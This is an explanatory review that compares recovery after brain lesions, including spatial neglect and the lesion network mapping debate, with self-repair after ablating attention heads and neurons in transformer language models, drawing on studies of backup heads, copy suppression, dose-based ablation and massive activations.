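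The choice of test also matters, as Saj, Verdon and colleagues point out in *'The anatomy underlying acute versus chronic spatial neglect' also depends on clinical tests*, a letter about Karnath's study. Some patients ignore one side of the space around them, while others ignore one side of each object wherever it is. Chechlacz and colleagues found that, in the early months after a stroke, these two forms were linked to different frontal damage. If one form fades faster than the other, a single overall score will measure a different mixture of the two each time patients are tested.

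### Choosing a date

Researchers also disagree about what counts as early. In the staging system that Jia and colleagues used, the first week is acute, the period after six months is chronic, and the time between is subacute. By that standard, the 12-day test in Karnath's study was subacute. The "acute" test in *A behavioral analysis of spatial neglect and its recovery after stroke* took place at 15 days on average. The patients were also in a brain-scanning study, so the researchers waited at least ten days for the regulation of blood flow to return to normal.

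Testing at around two weeks avoids some of the early swelling and disturbed blood flow, and most patients still have much of their recovery ahead. But diaschisis may still be present then, and Jia and colleagues note that other researchers have found it in the chronic stage too.

The right delay for a late test depends on the ability being tested. According to Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten, movement usually recovers most in the first 30 days, whereas language can keep improving for up to a year. Tests three months after a stroke may therefore measure a fairly stable deficit in arm movement but a language deficit that is still changing.

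The areas that support language may also change during this time. Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten describe work by Saur and colleagues (2006) on people with aphasia. Early on, better language was associated with more activity in the right-hemisphere counterpart of Broca's region. In the chronic phase, activity had shifted back to the left hemisphere, around the damage. A second stroke, in the right hemisphere, might therefore impair language more in the early weeks than a year later, though activity alone doesn't show that patients needed the right-hemisphere area.

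Moore and colleagues advise against combining early and late scans in one analysis, because recovery adds noise. Some of their own scans were taken more than 30 days after the stroke, but this was not a problem because they used simulated scores.

If researchers can test patients only once, the best time depends on the study's purpose. Early testing is better for finding the areas that a healthy brain relies on, although some of these areas may only keep others working. Late testing is better for predicting which patients will stay impaired. Testing the same patients at both times is better still, because it shows who recovered and lets researchers look for damage shared by those who did not.

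### Inferring remote effects from healthy brains

An outline of the dead tissue doesn't show how the stroke affected the rest of the brain. Bartolomeo and Thiebaut de Schotten cite work by Hillis and colleagues showing that two deep lesions can look alike on a scan but affect patients very differently, depending on how they disturb distant cortex. Researchers often have no scan of that disturbance, so many estimate it with lesion network mapping.

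The idea is that damage in different places can cause the same symptom by disrupting the same network. Researchers first mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain. They then use scans of healthy people at rest, often 1,000 of them, to measure how closely activity at the lesion's location rises and falls with activity everywhere else. This maps the regions that the damaged tissue was probably connected to. Finally, they combine the maps of all patients with the symptom and look for regions that appear in most of the maps, for example at least 75%.

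*Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection*, which uses scans of 100 healthy young people, gives two advantages of this approach. It needs only the scans that hospitals already take, and it can estimate the connections of tissue that is now dead, which nobody can measure in the patient. The approach also works for large samples, and *Lesion Network Mapping of Acute Neurological Deficits and Its Prognostic Value* applied it to seven kinds of early deficit, including weakness, neglect and loss of language, in 565 stroke patients.

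### Do different symptoms give the same map?

Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (January 2026) that the method tends to produce similar maps whatever the symptom. Published networks for addiction, migraine, stuttering and a disrupted sense of controlling one's own actions had correlations with one another of 0.62 to 0.89. Moving the lesions to random places often gave nearly the same map.

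They traced this to the mathematics. The healthy people's scans yield one large table, C, in which each row lists how strongly one region is connected to all the others. If M is a table recording which regions each patient has lost, the whole procedure amounts to

network map = sum over patients of (M × C)

The method adds together the rows for the damaged regions. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which shows only which regions are best connected overall. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number, the correlation between the total and the sum of all the rows was already above 0.62.

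Suppose a region H has a connection of 0.6 with each of three regions, P, Q and R, which have connections of only 0.1 with one another. Lesions in P and Q cause one symptom, and lesions in Q and R cause another. Leaving out each region's connection with itself, the totals are:

| Region | Symptom 1 (lesions in P and Q) | Symptom 2 (lesions in Q and R) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
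| Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Both maps highlight H because it is strongly connected to everything. No patient has damage there, and it may have nothing to do with either symptom.

The last column shows how defenders of the method try to solve this problem. They compare the map for one symptom with maps for others, so that the influence of H cancels out and only the differences remain. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that the psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi and the neurologist Michael Fox, one of the method's developers, reanalysed their own data and concluded that the maps were specific to particular conditions. Siddiqi says the critics did not apply his group's tests of specificity. Fox concedes that his group had never published clear instructions for the full analysis.

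Van den Heuvel and colleagues considered such tests, but they think the tests largely measure how far a map departs from the same general pattern. When they compared 78 maps with maps from randomly placed artificial lesions, 70 did not stand out even by a lenient standard. Nine basic features of the healthy connections explained an average of 93% of the variation in the maps for which they had lesion data. Little of the variation can therefore be specific to a disorder, though a small difference could still be real.

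Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, added a stricter test to the method. They moved each patient's lesion to random places 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and how much the lesions overlapped. A region counted only if it was connected to more of the real lesions than random placement would predict. A well-connected region like H therefore had to be connected to more of the real lesions than a poorly connected one did.

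Some maps passed and others did not:

| Lesions | Number | Regions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the visual part of the thalamus |
| Amnesia | 43 | Cingulate cortex and hippocampus |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, part of the striatum |
| Migraine | 11 | None |
| A mixture from ten conditions | 100 | None |
| Artificial lesions | 100 | None |

The mixed and artificial lesions produced nothing, which is reassuring. The visual result is less impressive than it looks, because lesions that impair vision are often in the visual system already, and ordinary lesion-symptom mapping could probably have found it. Amnesia is a better test, but about half of the amnesia lesions were in the thalamus, and van den Heuvel and colleagues had already found that the published amnesia map barely resembled the general pattern. The method may work best when the lesions are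 fairly close together, although its main attraction was making sense of lesions scattered across the brain. Cui and colleagues also had lesion data for addiction and neglect, two conditions in the original critique, but their main results don't include separate maps for either.

Fox argues in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* that the most important test is whether the maps help patients, which several trials are now examining. That is a fair standard for treatment, but a successful trial wouldn't settle the dispute about function, because stimulating a well-connected region could help people with many different conditions without being specific to any of them.

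The neuroscientist František Váša points to a 2020 study in which lesion network mapping failed to predict stroke patients' deficits. The method also can't follow diaschisis as it fades, because it uses the same healthy people's scans whether a patient had a stroke three days or three years ago, so a lesion's estimated connections never change. Researchers have to scan the patients themselves to find out whether a distant region is working poorly in the first week and normally a year later.

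## What happens when part of a language model with fixed weights is removed?

A trained language model can often offset the loss of one of its parts even though its connection strengths, called weights, stay fixed. This self-repair happens within a single run of the model, so it can't come from practice or slow adjustment.

### The parts of a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers. Every layer calculates new numbers and adds them to the list, which is therefore a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write a layer as

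z(l) = z(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z(l) is the running sum after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. Attention heads run in parallel and bring in information from earlier tokens. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the running sum and adds its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its response. Heads and neurons can respond to what earlier layers added, but not to what later layers will add.

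After the last layer, the model normalises the running sum by dividing it by a measure of its size. It then calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

### Direct and total effects

Because the final list is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each component adds to a logit if they hold the normalisation fixed. This amount is the component's direct effect, which excludes any influence it has through later heads and neurons.

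The total effect includes that influence. To measure the total effect, researchers ablate the component, which means replacing its output while the model runs, and see how much the logit changes. They can replace the output with zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation) or its output on other text (resample ablation).

One might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also deprives later components of input. McGrath and colleagues found that it was usually smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the gap to define self-repair:

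self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes this 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative result would mean that the ablation had also reduced later components' total contribution to the logit.

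### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Kevin Wang and colleagues reported the first case of compensation in 2022, in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads. They gave it text such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A few heads, called name movers, are largely responsible for copying the right name to the end. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more than before.

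McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model built like DeepMind's Chinchilla, using prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, one later attention layer then added much more to the top-ranked token's logit, while most others hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, but it was only partial.

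The late MLPs normally lowered the logit of the leading token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was removed. This accounted for some of the compensation, and some came from other components that raised the logit more than before.

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, since this model was trained without it. Dropout is an obvious explanation for backups because it switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them.

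### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text from the models' training data instead of one kind of prompt. The models included several sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. When they ablated heads in later layers, the components that followed often compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair, but usually not completely.

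The amount of repair also varied from token to token, even for the same head, from almost none to enough to raise the correct token's logit above its value before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and identified two mechanisms.

One is normalisation. If ablating a head makes the running sum smaller, the model divides it by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. With S and S′ as the divisors before and after the ablation, and no other change in later components,

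Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss, even though no later head or neuron has responded.

How often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Some self-repair may therefore be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no text would produce.

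Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes about 30%, but they describe this figure both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect. In the example with 0.5 lost and 0.3 repaired, normalisation would contribute 0.09 under the first description and 0.15 under the second. They treat the figure as a rough indication.

In the other mechanism, later neurons partly cancel what an earlier head adds. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, leaving 0.3. If researchers ablate the head, the neuron stops subtracting. The logit falls by only 0.3 instead of 1, so the self-repair is 0.7.

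A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons mattered most varied with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten most important in more than 16% of cases.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest why several heads might be able to do the same job. Each layer may make a small correction to the prediction so far, so once one head has done the job, later heads have less left to correct. In support of this, backup name movers start copying names when they receive the running sum that the main name movers normally receive. However, the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic types of head, so this explanation can't apply to the whole model.

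### Heads that matter only after others are gone

If a head matters only when others are missing, ablating heads one at a time will make it look unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of primary heads. They score it by how much its effect grows:

score = effect with the primary heads removed − effect with them present

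The effect is how much the model's predictions change across its whole vocabulary, with more weight on probable tokens. An irrelevant head scores about zero because it has little effect either time. A head that is equally important both times also scores zero, while a backup head scores high.

They tested the method on the naming task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified three main name movers and eight backups. They measured performance by the margin, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. It was 2.57 in the intact model, and zero ablation reduced it as follows:

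| Heads ablated together | Fall in the margin | Sum of the falls when each head is ablated alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Eight backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All eleven | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Ablating all eleven at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations added together. Two lesions that each do little harm alone can interact in the same way. About half of the margin remained even then, so other parts of the model must also favour the right name.

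The score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution method that uses only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, the score's figure was about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

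However, the backups are partly visible in the intact model. Looking for heads whose activity rises and falls with that of the name movers did almost as well, at 93%. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups, though the others might be backups that nobody had identified.

To test whether the backups really carry the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the backups, making them add exactly what they would have added in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57. So the backups' response does matter, but it can't account for all of the repair. The direct contributions to the margin show where the rest came from:

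| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

Gong and colleagues credit the backups with preserving the margin, but the other heads made up for slightly more of the loss than the backups did. The total contribution of those other heads favoured the wrong name in the intact model and the right name after the removal. Rescaling by the normalisation can't explain this reversal, because it would enlarge their total contribution without changing its sign.

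Callum McDougall and colleagues found that one of the other heads lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict, which they called copy suppression. Without the name movers, the model predicts the right name less strongly before this head acts, so the head suppresses it less.

Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters: three sizes of Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. They removed the four heads that contributed most to this ability, together with the ten that scored highest on their measure. In every model this did more damage than removing ten random heads instead. But in three of the eight, removing the next ten heads of the same type as the original four did even more damage. These results show that the method finds important heads,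 but they are weaker evidence that those heads were dormant.

### A behaviour without an obvious backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup for a different ability and did not find a strong one. They tested whether GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B could tell when a sentence should continue with a person, as in "The bridge was inspected by the", or with a thing, as in "The bridge was flooded by the". They studied the sentences on which the models succeeded.

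They ranked the connections between components by importance and looked for the smallest set, or circuit, that reproduced at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. They then removed this circuit and repeated the search in what was left. The best replacement circuit reproduced less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement reproduced 1.6% to 5.6%.

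This is good evidence against a compact backup that works as soon as the main circuit is removed. Punzo and colleagues accept that a backup could still be spread over many connections, or that another search method might find one.

Self-repair may also be more likely when researchers remove a late step and leave its inputs available. One of the most important connections carries the words into the first MLP, and the circuits use information from the verb that is available very early. Removing this connection could keep a backup from getting the information it needs. In the naming task, Gong and colleagues removed heads near the end of the model, so both names in the text were still available to the backups.

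### A standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains self-repair as a loss of opposition, rather than as something switching on. In the intact model, some later components already oppose a signal. Ablating the source of that signal reduces their opposition, and the more signal is lost, the more the opposition falls.

Ahmad and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B that were trained to follow instructions. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers call these neurons the core.

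Instead of simply removing the core's signal, they set each core neuron to a series of values. They express each value v as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the neuron's normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the statement being tested. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 gives the neuron its value on the partner statement.

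Suppose a neuron's value is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then m is 5 and Δ is −6. Setting the neuron to 5 gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives 2 × 5 / (−6), or about −1.7. Besides removing the signal, zero ablation has pushed the neuron past its normal value for a false statement. With mean ablation, the dose can also vary widely between pairs of statements, and in these experiments it reached a size of 5.1.

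At each dose, the researchers measured how much later components contributed to the right answer. They did this by giving each component the value it would have on the partner statement and seeing how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, they found that the contribution E roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about truth, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens, while one with positive γ is a relay, which contributes less.

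For one neuron in Mistral, own was about −0.39 and γ about −0.40. It therefore contributed −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and almost nothing at a dose of −1. The neuron followed the same rule throughout, but a researcher who compared only the intact model with one ablated state would see its contribution rise and might conclude that it had started to compensate.

Of the 81 later components studied, most of them single neurons, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cutoff. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked.

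The weights alone also partly predicted the size of a component's slope. Slopes tended to be larger when the pattern a component responds to more closely matched what the core adds to the running sum, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the view that the relationship exists before any ablation, though the match doesn't show whether a component is a counterweight or a relay.

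The straight line is only an approximation. When fitted to three doses, it explained 65–91% of the variation at two held-out doses in between, but a gentle curve predicted those points with about a sixth of the squared error. Responses usually levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the line often fails for the ablations that push a neuron furthest from its normal values.

The sample of 81 components included only ones that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about components in general. The main results come from a single task, in models with at most 9 billion parameters.

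Ahmad and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the naming task in GPT-2 Small. They varied the output of two name movers and measured ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. An eighth head's response was curved but became linear once they also controlled the copy-suppression head. The remaining two barely responded.

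### Dormant or already at work?

The two accounts conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Suppose a primary head's signal falls in four equal steps, and three later heads respond in different ways. With invented numbers, their contributions to the right answer might be:

| Share of the primary signal left | Opposing head | Dormant head with a gradual response | Dormant head with a switch |
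|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| 25% | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0% | 0 | 8 | 8 |

All three heads repair 8 units in the end. Ahmad and colleagues' law fits the opposing head and the gradual head, which have the same slope, but not the head with a switch. A head that has no effect in the intact model can therefore still be a counterweight by their definition. Gong and colleagues use such a head in a mathematical example of a backup that ordinary ablation would not detect. Its contribution is proportional to how much of the primary signal is missing.

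Gong and colleagues' measurements also look more gradual than switch-like. They reduced the name movers' output to zero in four equal steps. At each level, including the intact one, they ablated a backup and measured how much the margin fell. The average fall was 0.047 with the name movers intact, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 as their output was reduced to zero. The increases are almost equal, which supports Ahmad and colleagues' view of the shape of the response.

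But the first figure is already positive, so the backups help slightly in the intact model. This goes against the claim that the components responsible for self-repair oppose the signal before any ablation. That claim is much more accurate for the copy-suppression head than for the backups as a group.

The near-equal steps don't rule out a switch either, because they are averages over eight heads and many prompts. If each head switched on abruptly, but at a different point on each prompt, the average could still rise smoothly. Ahmad and colleagues also averaged over hundreds of statements. They accept that it would contradict their account if a component had almost no slope in the intact model and became active only after an ablation. To find such a component, researchers would need to follow individual heads on individual prompts while reducing the signal in small steps.

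Gong and colleagues use head 6 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (numbering from zero) as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name-mover heads. But in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, it was one of the two heads that barely responded.

The results may differ because the two groups removed different information. Ahmad and colleagues shifted the name movers' output towards its value with the two names swapped, so these heads always added some information about a name. Gong and colleagues set the output to zero. A backup head that responds when no name arrives, but not to which name arrives, would react only to zero ablation. This response would not show up on the dose scale, which measures only the difference between two prompts, not what they have in common. One group also measured a direct effect and the other a total effect,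 so a fair comparison would need both interventions on this head with the same measure.

Backups and copy suppression may also depend on different inputs. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers took Pythia-410M and removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text. As they did so, the backups responded more and copy suppression fell almost to nothing. They then left the retrieval heads in place but removed their direct contribution to the input of selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again suppressed the answer less, but the backups hardly responded.

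The copy-suppression heads therefore seem to react directly to what the retrieval heads add, while the backup heads need some other change that follows a full ablation. The backup heads' response could still be gradual, but one mechanism that directly opposes the missing signal is unlikely to explain both responses.

Researchers could extend Gong and colleagues' freezing test to measure how much each mechanism contributes to the repair. After removing the name movers from GPT-2 Small, they could freeze the copy-suppression head at its normal output, then do the same with the backups alone, and then with both. If freezing the copy-suppression head eliminated most of the repair, standing opposition would be the main explanation. If freezing the backups had a larger effect, their added help would matter more, whether they respond gradually or switch on.

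## How does compensation in a brain compare with compensation in a fixed network?

Most of the ways a brain recovers require neurons or connections to change, so a trained language model can't recover in those ways. It can only use connections it already has, as mice do when one half of the premotor cortex restores a plan in the other.

Researchers have drawn some of the comparisons themselves. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, call a model's recovery during further training "neuroplasticity", and Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, compare such training with therapy for aphasia. The other matches in this table are inferences from separate experiments on brains and models:

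| Process | In a brain | In a model with fixed weights | If training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Neurons return to their usual activity over hours or days | No, though normalisation rescales activity within a run | Only indirectly, since training corrects errors, not activity levels |
| Relearning | Practice changes synapses | No | Yes |
| Takeover | An area does work it did not do before | No, though a backup can do more of what it already could | Yes |
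| Change of strategy | The animal finds another way to succeed | Only if the weights already support the other way | Yes |
| Correction by existing connections | Connected areas restore a lost signal | Yes, as self-repair | Yes |
| Remote disruption | Intact areas work badly without their usual input, but often recover | Yes, and it never fades | Training can reduce it |

Normalisation is the closest a fixed model comes to homeostatic regulation, but it acts at once and carries nothing over to the next run. It also keeps the whole running sum at a standard size without returning any particular component to its usual activity. It can even overcompensate. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could respond, the correct token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been helping to raise it.

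A fixed model can adapt a little while it generates text, because its earlier words become part of its input and it may correct a mistake in them. This resembles a change of strategy, but it lasts only as long as those words remain in the input.

### What a spared behaviour means

An animal that can still do a task weeks after a lesion may have relearned it. A fixed model can't relearn, so if it still does the task after an ablation, the remaining parts could already do it, at least with the output that the researchers substituted for the ablated part's.

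A network can keep performing a task after an ablation even if the ablated part was contributing to it. GPT-2 Small still favours the right name without its name movers, which normally produce much of that preference. Some parts may have no substitute, though, since Punzo and colleagues found no compact backup for the circuits they removed.

The surviving behaviour may also come from a route that the intact model never uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen when researchers replace part of a model's internal state with values from another text. Suppose two numbers describe the state, and it always stays within 5 units of zero on ordinary texts. One text produces (5, 0) and another produces (0, 5). Combining the first number from one with the second from the other gives (5, 5), which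 is about 7.1 units from zero, so no ordinary text produces this combination even though each number is normal on its own.

A later neuron might respond only when both numbers are high, which never happens on ordinary text but does happen after the replacement. If that neuron happens to push the model towards the answer the researchers expected, the experiment will seem to confirm their account of how the model works. Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious".

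Other unnatural states are harmless because later layers ignore the difference. If h is the normal state, v is the change and W is the table of weights that reads the state, the change has no effect on the result when

W(h + v) = Wh

Grant and colleagues found unnatural states with three common methods, but their examples of hidden routes are artificial, so they don't show how often real experiments go wrong in this way. Measuring how far a state is from normal wouldn't show this either. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this distance responds to both harmless and pernicious changes, and that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason.

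### Why ablation resembles acute silencing

The later layers of a model were trained with all the earlier parts present. An ablation suddenly gives them input they have never received, much as silencing Nif deprived HVC of its usual input in the finches. A deficit may therefore be an off-target effect on intact layers.

The comparison with the finches is an inference, but researchers who ablate models know that removing one component can disrupt others. Rushing and Nanda call it "downstream breakage" when later components do worse after a helpful head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.8, breakage accounts for the other 0.3.

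Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, tried to separate the two sources of the deficit that ablation causes. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the text. "Spoofing" occurs when the replacement output gives later parts of the model misleading information, either because it resembles the output for some other text or because it contradicts what the rest of the model has computed.

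Their method replaces a component's output with whichever constant does the least harm, found by trial and adjustment. A constant carries no information about the particular text, so any extra harm from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They measured harm as the change in the model's predictions on the naming task in GPT-2 Small:

| Usual replacement | Harm from the best constant, as a share of harm from the usual replacement (median component) |
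|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Output on another text | 17.7% |
| Average output | 33.0% |

For a typical component, almost nine tenths of the harm from zero ablation did not come from losing information about the text. This is strong evidence that zero ablation can make a component seem to supply much more information than it does, though the result covers only one task in one small model.

In an animal, a disturbance like this may fade before the researchers test again. It can't fade in a fixed model, because running the model without a head, even a million times, doesn't change the other parts. The effect is therefore as acute on the last run as on the first.

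### Zero or average: a test for permissive roles

Choosing between zero and the average can help to show what kind of contribution a part makes. Suppose a later component answers "yes" if it receives at least 12 units, and "no" otherwise. In one model, part P always sends it 10 units, and another part adds 4 when the right answer is "yes". P is permissive. In a second model, P sends 14 units for "yes" and 6 for "no", and no other part contributes. Here P is instructive. If half the questions have the answer "yes", the scores are:

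| Role of P | Intact | P replaced with zero | P replaced with its average, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Instructive | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Zero ablation gives the same result in both models, but mean ablation gives different results because it keeps the steady support and removes only what varies with the question.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a real case that closely fits the permissive pattern. In LLaMA2-7B, up to four numbers in the running sum are enormous. The largest averages about 2,557, compared with a size of about 0.2 for a typical number. These enormous values appear at the first word and at the first full stop or line break, and they barely change with the text. Later attention heads concentrate on these positions and use them as a constant.

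When the researchers set these four numbers to zero in one early layer, the model's average score on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, below the score of about 40% expected from guessing. When they set the numbers to their averages instead, the score was 68.94%. Zeroing four numbers of ordinary size did no harm. The later layers evidently depend on these large values, but the values contain almost no information about the particular text.

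Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. A perplexity of 7 is as bad as choosing evenly among seven tokens. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Large values set to zero | Large values set to their average |
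|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | About 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Large, steady values are therefore essential in some models and nearly dispensable in others. Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models need them. In Phi-4, the later layers may not need the values, or something else may make up for them.

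Zero ablation can also make unrelated parts look important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components share one running sum, so zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt others that matter. When the researchers reduced a model to the parts a task needed, they had to keep more parts if they zeroed the rest than if they replaced the rest with their average values.

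Mean ablation is not a perfect test either. In the second model above, P's average output is 10 units, a value it never sends. The result also depends on the texts used. Suppose a head's output encodes the language of a text. If all the prompts are in English, that output hardly changes, so replacing it with its average does no harm and the head looks permissive. But if the prompts are in several languages, the same replacement removes information the model needs.

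Li and Janson's method shares this limitation. If a part only supplies steady support, replacing it with the best constant would do no harm, so all the harm from zeroing it would count as spoofing.

An equivalent experiment in finches would silence Nif while artificially supplying HVC with Nif's average excitation. If HVC needs only steady excitation, the song should survive. This would be very hard in a bird but easy in Otchy and colleagues' computer model, where researchers could replace the varying current from Nif with its average.

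### Removing a part and training further

The closest equivalent of a chronic lesion is to remove part of a model and train the rest without it. The remaining parts can then adjust to the loss through any of the processes that depend on learning.

Machine-learning researchers have debated a similar procedure that removes parts of the input, such as regions of an image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) recommends removing the supposedly important parts of every input and retraining the model. Without retraining, accuracy might drop because the altered inputs are unlike those the model was trained on, and not because information was lost. The paper notes that accuracy may not fall if another part of the input carries the same information.

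*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) makes this objection. Retraining lets the model use remaining information that it had not been using before, so the removed parts look less important than they were. Neuroscientists face the same choice between acute and chronic tests.

Lo and colleagues applied the procedure to a model's neurons. They trained language models to pick out names of people, places and organisations, then removed the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. For comparison, they also removed a random half from one model. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how many names the model found with how many of its answers were right:

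| Model and neurons removed | Before | After removal | After two more passes through the training data | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

As DistilBERT recovered, much of its response to place names moved from its last layer to earlier ones. The neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to related words before. For example, one that had responded to "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus". This resembles Makin and Krakauer's view that recovery in the brain builds on existing abilities, although Lo and colleagues warn against drawing a firm link from their data.

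The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing the place-name neurons did less harm than removing random ones, so they can't have been the most important neurons for the task. The model also ended up better than it started, so some of the gain came from extra training. Giving an intact model the same training would show how much.

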